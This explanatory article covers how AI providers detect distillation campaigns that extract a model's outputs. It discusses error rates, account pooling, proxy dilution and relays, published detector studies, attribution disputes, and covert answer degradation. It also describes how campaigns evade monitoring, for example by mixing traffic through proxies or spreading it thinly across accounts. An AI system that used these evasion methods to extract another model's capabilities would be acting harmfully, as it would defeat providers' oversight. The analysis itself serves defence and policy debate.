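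A classifier's errors on one customer's traffic are rarely independent. If it wrongly flags one loan application written with a bank's template, it will probably flag the next one too, and the bank could collect hundreds of flags in an afternoon. A provider should therefore count repeated flags on one template as roughly one piece of evidence.

False alarms are a bigger problem for heavy users. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a trap for people who extract a model's knowledge. Because testing single queries can understate the risk to heavy users, the paper also reports a simulation of 500 innocent sessions of 50 medical queries each. At one setting, the defence wrongly triggered in 21 sessions, or 4.2 percent, and a stricter threshold cut this to 1.3 percent.

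A false positive rate calculated over clusters of accounts can understate how many people a mistake affects. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 innocent clusters and wrongly flags one, for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If that cluster is a reseller with 20,000 accounts and the other 999 have ten accounts each, the mistake affects about two-thirds of the innocent accounts.

False alarms also accumulate over time. Khilar's detectors tested for a campaign every week, with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, but a quarter of 16-week runs with no campaign had at least one alarm. A stricter method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, but it typically caught a simulated maths campaign in the third week instead of the first. A small student model trained on as many examples as the campaign had collected by then would have gained 12.7 points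 on GSM8K, compared with 8.8 after one week.

A large test can also leave the error rate uncertain if its samples aren't independent. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 samples of innocent traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week reflect the same homework deadlines and trends. If the test is treated as 24 independent trials, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 12 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent for 960 independent trials.

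### What pooling accounts adds

Weak evidence becomes stronger when a provider has more prompts to examine. Suppose a certain instruction appears in 20 percent of a campaign's prompts and 10 percent of innocent ones. With 33 prompts from one account, the instruction would typically multiply the odds of distillation by about 4. With 1,640 prompts from 50 such accounts, the same calculation gives a factor of more than 10³¹. Pooling the accounts does help, but that factor is far too high because the calculation treats prompts from a single script as independent.

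Khilar's simulated campaigns were about this size, with 50 accounts that each sent as many prompts as an ordinary user. Detectors that examined accounts one at a time caught the maths campaign in at most 1 percent of weeks. A detector that looked for groups with shared interests caught it in 93 percent of the same weeks.

At least 94 percent of the accounts in the flagged groups belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts, so an alarm gives investigators only a partial list to start from. Investigators can also use prompts to extend a list that began with other evidence, such as payment records. When Khilar supplied 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, a search for accounts with similar prompts recovered 96 to 100 percent of all the campaign's accounts. That test favored the method because the search was given the campaign's size in advance.

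Pooling was much less effective against other campaigns. The same detector caught a coding campaign in 62 percent of weeks, but caught a campaign based on Alpaca's broad mix of tasks in only 1 percent. When a campaign controlled 2.5 percent of accounts or fewer, which is still a large share for a real provider, Khilar found no detector that both caught it reliably and kept false alarms near the target.

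### Proxy services and dilution

Pooling also brings in innocent traffic, especially when a proxy network mixes distillation prompts with other customers' requests to make detection harder, as Anthropic says one did. Every measure based on shares then moves toward normal. Suppose 90 percent of a campaign's prompts request reasoning, compared with 5 percent of other customers' prompts. If the campaign makes up a tenth of a proxy's traffic, the overall share is

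0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5%

A proxy used mainly by students could reach 13.5 percent without any distillation.

Mixing attack prompts with ordinary traffic has a more severe effect on maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that Liu and colleagues used to compare batches of prompts. Its squared value shrinks with the square of the campaign's share of the batch. At a 5 percent share, the signal is 0.05², or 1/400, of its strength in a batch made up entirely of attack prompts. Random differences between innocent batches shrink only in inverse proportion to the number of prompts, so when the campaign's share halves, the provider needs about four times as many prompts to detect it.

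Liu and colleagues tested their detector on five pairings of attack and normal queries, with attack queries making up 5 percent of the total. It caught 1.2 percent of batches of 100 queries and 74.4 percent of batches of 1,500.

If a proxy's requests have different system prompts or fall into separate conversations, a provider can undo some of the dilution by scoring each group separately. Dilution also affects counts less than shares. If a proxy sends ten thousand copies of a known extraction prompt, requests from students using the same proxy lower that prompt's share of the traffic but not its count.

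Another approach is to compare the direction in which accounts differ from normal traffic, ignoring how far they differ. If half of an account's prompts are maths exercises and half are ordinary messages, the account leans toward maths less strongly than one that sends only maths exercises, but in the same direction. Khilar mixed real users' prompts into every campaign account until they made up half of the traffic. The detector that compared directions caught the maths campaign in 50 to 96 percent of weeks, depending on the set-up, while two related detectors caught it in none.

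None of this helps when a company relays its own customers' requests, because there may be no separate distillation prompts to find. Moonshot's relayed traffic averaged about six requests per account per day. If each account's traffic looks statistically like that of the users behind it, Khilar's limit applies and prompts alone cannot reveal the relay. A relay might still be detectable if it interleaves several people's conversations in one account, but Khilar didn't simulate a relay and calls this the most important remaining experiment.

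### Tests of content-based detectors

No public study measures how well prompts reveal distillation in real traffic from a known campaign. The available tests either mix attack prompts with ordinary ones or simulate all of the traffic.

| Study | Traffic | Baseline | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Public datasets, with 14 pairings of attack and normal queries | Six older detectors, with 7 to 17% false alarms | 0.3% of batches | 100% of pure attack batches; 59% when attacks are 5% of a batch |
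| Khilar | 17 weeks of WildChat with planted maths campaigns | Per-account detectors, which caught almost nothing in earlier weeks | About 2% of weeks | 86 to 100% of weeks |
| Lee | Simulated user sessions | The same detector, scored against imperfect labels | Not comparable | Precision-recall score of 0.993, or 0.313 with imperfect labels |
| *Let Them Steal* | 500 simulated innocent sessions | None | 1.3 to 4.2% of sessions at two settings | Not part of this test |

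Liu and colleagues' comparison shows how much the choice of false alarm rate matters. One of the older methods, based on Mahalanobis distance, caught 70.5 percent of batches in which 5 percent of the queries were attacks, compared with 59 percent for their own detector. But it also flagged 14.2 percent of innocent batches. PRADA, which was designed for attacks on image models, did worse than chance in its original form, flagging 51.6 percent of innocent users' traffic and 49 percent of attackers'.

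Providers also need a clean record of normal traffic to compare new traffic with. When Liu and colleagues let attack queries make up 5 percent of that record, their detector flagged 62.7 percent of clean batches and caught only 0.3 percent of batches that also contained 5 percent attack queries. It had learned to treat the mixture as normal, so clean traffic looked abnormal. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation campaigns have been running since at least late 2024, so some providers' older logs probably contain them.

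Lee's study tests a different weakness: providers don't know for certain which past customers were guilty. Lee simulated a company's traffic, including distillation and seven other kinds of abuse, and trained a detector on features of each session such as timing, refusals and the volume of requests, so the study tests behaviour more than wording. The detector's score is its average precision (the share of flagged sessions that are malicious) across all levels of detection, and a perfect detector scores 1.

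The detector scored 0.993 against the simulation's true labels, but only 0.313 against the labels a company's safety team would realistically have, which arrive late and are sometimes wrong about a whole account. A detector that finds a campaign the team missed appears to raise a false alarm. A provider that checks a new detector only against accounts it has already banned may therefore reject a very good one, or keep one that repeats the provider's past mistakes.

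Lee suggests that providers don't publish labelled traffic because doing so would reveal how much abuse had got through, create legal risks and show attackers which signals the detectors use. These concerns are reasonable, but without the data, outsiders have to rely on studies of simulated distillation and companies' descriptions of real cases.

### The dispute over intent

Anthropic argued in February that the pattern of the prompts reflected "deliberate capability extraction". OpenAI was more careful about the July activity, which it called "consistent with adversarial distillation". Even if distillation would produce these patterns, the likelihood ratio also depends on how often innocent groups produce them, and neither company has published that rate.

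DeepSeek's campaign in February is the easiest to doubt, because 150,000 exchanges could be evaluation. That is about 11 runs of the MMLU benchmark, and a company testing several versions of a model could easily need that many. Even the grading requests are ambiguous, because a developer comparing versions of a model on medical advice can send Claude the same question, answer and rubric as one collecting rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says the requests made Claude function as a reward model, but that depends on whether the scores were used in training.

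Two other kinds of request are harder to explain as evaluation. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind completed responses and produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to political questions. Both kinds produce new text suited to training, whereas an evaluator normally wants a verdict on existing text. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were of either kind, so its account would also fit a mixture of evaluation and data collection.

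Providers can reply that they didn't rely on prompts alone, and Anthropic's attributions also rested on metadata and other outside evidence. That evidence greatly strengthens the case, since an account belonging to a rival's researcher is far more likely than an average account to be collecting training data. But researchers at AI companies are also the people most likely to run large evaluations, and metadata can link prompts to DeepSeek without showing how it used the answers.

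The fake accounts and proxies are enough to justify a ban, but they don't prove distillation either. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that only wanted to compare Claude with its own model would also have to break the rules.

Evidence of what happened before or after the prompts is more convincing. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to the model's launch. Anthropic also describes an unnamed company that sent over 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the methods that worked. A security researcher might run such tests but would have no reason to run the larger campaign.

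OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot is harder to assess because, as CyberScoop reported, OpenAI has withheld its evidence. Publishing the extraction prompts could help the next campaign, but OpenAI could say how many unrelated groups its detector had flagged, and how many of those turned out to be innocent, without revealing the prompts.

The standard of proof matters more if governments act on these accusations. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes that the United States put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. It also proposes sanctions against individual researchers and engineers, and eventually against the companies. According to the article, each step depends on the government's ability to build a record of evidence. The Entity List requires only "reasonable cause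 to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", and the public record likely meets that test, according to the article.

Even if a provider proved beyond doubt that distillation had happened, people could still dispute whether it was wrong. Fudan University (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft.

### Acting on a suspicion

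How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting against a real distiller brings a benefit B and acting against an innocent customer does harm C, it makes sense to act when the probability of distillation is above

C / (B + C)

If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a justified one does good, the provider should be more than 90 percent sure that an account is harvesting before banning it. If an unnecessary identity check does only a twentieth as much harm as a useful one does good, about 5 percent is enough to justify a check, so the accounts in the base-rate example with an 8 percent chance of harvesting would qualify. Anthropic already requires some accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail. The result of a check is also new evidence, although an innocent user in a country where Claude isn't available would fail too.

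Khilar suggests a different test, in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with automatic backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time. With weekly periods, the test takes about three months.

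The US agencies recommend secretly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, which would be less visible. SecureWorld reports that the options include less thorough reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. Keeping the changes secret is meant to stop distillers from working around them.

These options differ greatly in how much they harm a customer the provider has misjudged. A different correct solution to a maths problem does an innocent user no harm. Less thorough reasoning could mean a missed bug or a worse answer to a medical question, and the customer wouldn't know to check it. A provider using the first detector in the base-rate example would give worse answers to about 1,000 innocent accounts in order to hinder 90 harvesters.

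Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A customer who loses an account can complain, and the provider learns from a justified complaint that its detector was wrong. But a customer who gets slightly worse answers may just conclude that the model isn't very good. The provider then never learns of the error, and its record of who was guilty, already unreliable in Lee's simulation, gets worse. Organised distillers who grade the answers they collect may be the first to notice the drop in quality.

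SecureWorld also points out that any high-volume customer may reasonably wonder whether their answers are being degraded, now that the advisory is public. A provider could reduce this worry by secretly changing answers only for groups it has identified through several kinds of evidence, and only in ways that leave the answers just as useful.

### The privacy cost of reading prompts

Khilar recommends that a person review each case before the provider takes action. This protects innocent customers from a detector's mistakes, but a reviewer then reads what those customers wrote. At the first detector's 8 percent precision, reviewers would look through about 11 innocent accounts for every harvester.

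Relayed requests expose people who never chose to deal with the provider. While investigating DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. One user, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, submitted surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another, using DeepSeek, exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Moonshot and DeepSeek were responsible for forwarding this material, but Anthropic could only find out what it was by examining it.

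Automated analysis reduces how much staff have to read, but it doesn't eliminate the privacy risk. Khilar warns that a system that pools every user's prompts into one statistic can leak information about those users in less obvious ways.

The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare evidence, because a campaign may spread its requests across all of them. According to SecureWorld, the advisory doesn't say who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. For a campaign that uses a template, providers could share only the fixed text and keep the contents of the slots private. Relayed requests have no fixed text, so comparing them would mean sharing what people had written.
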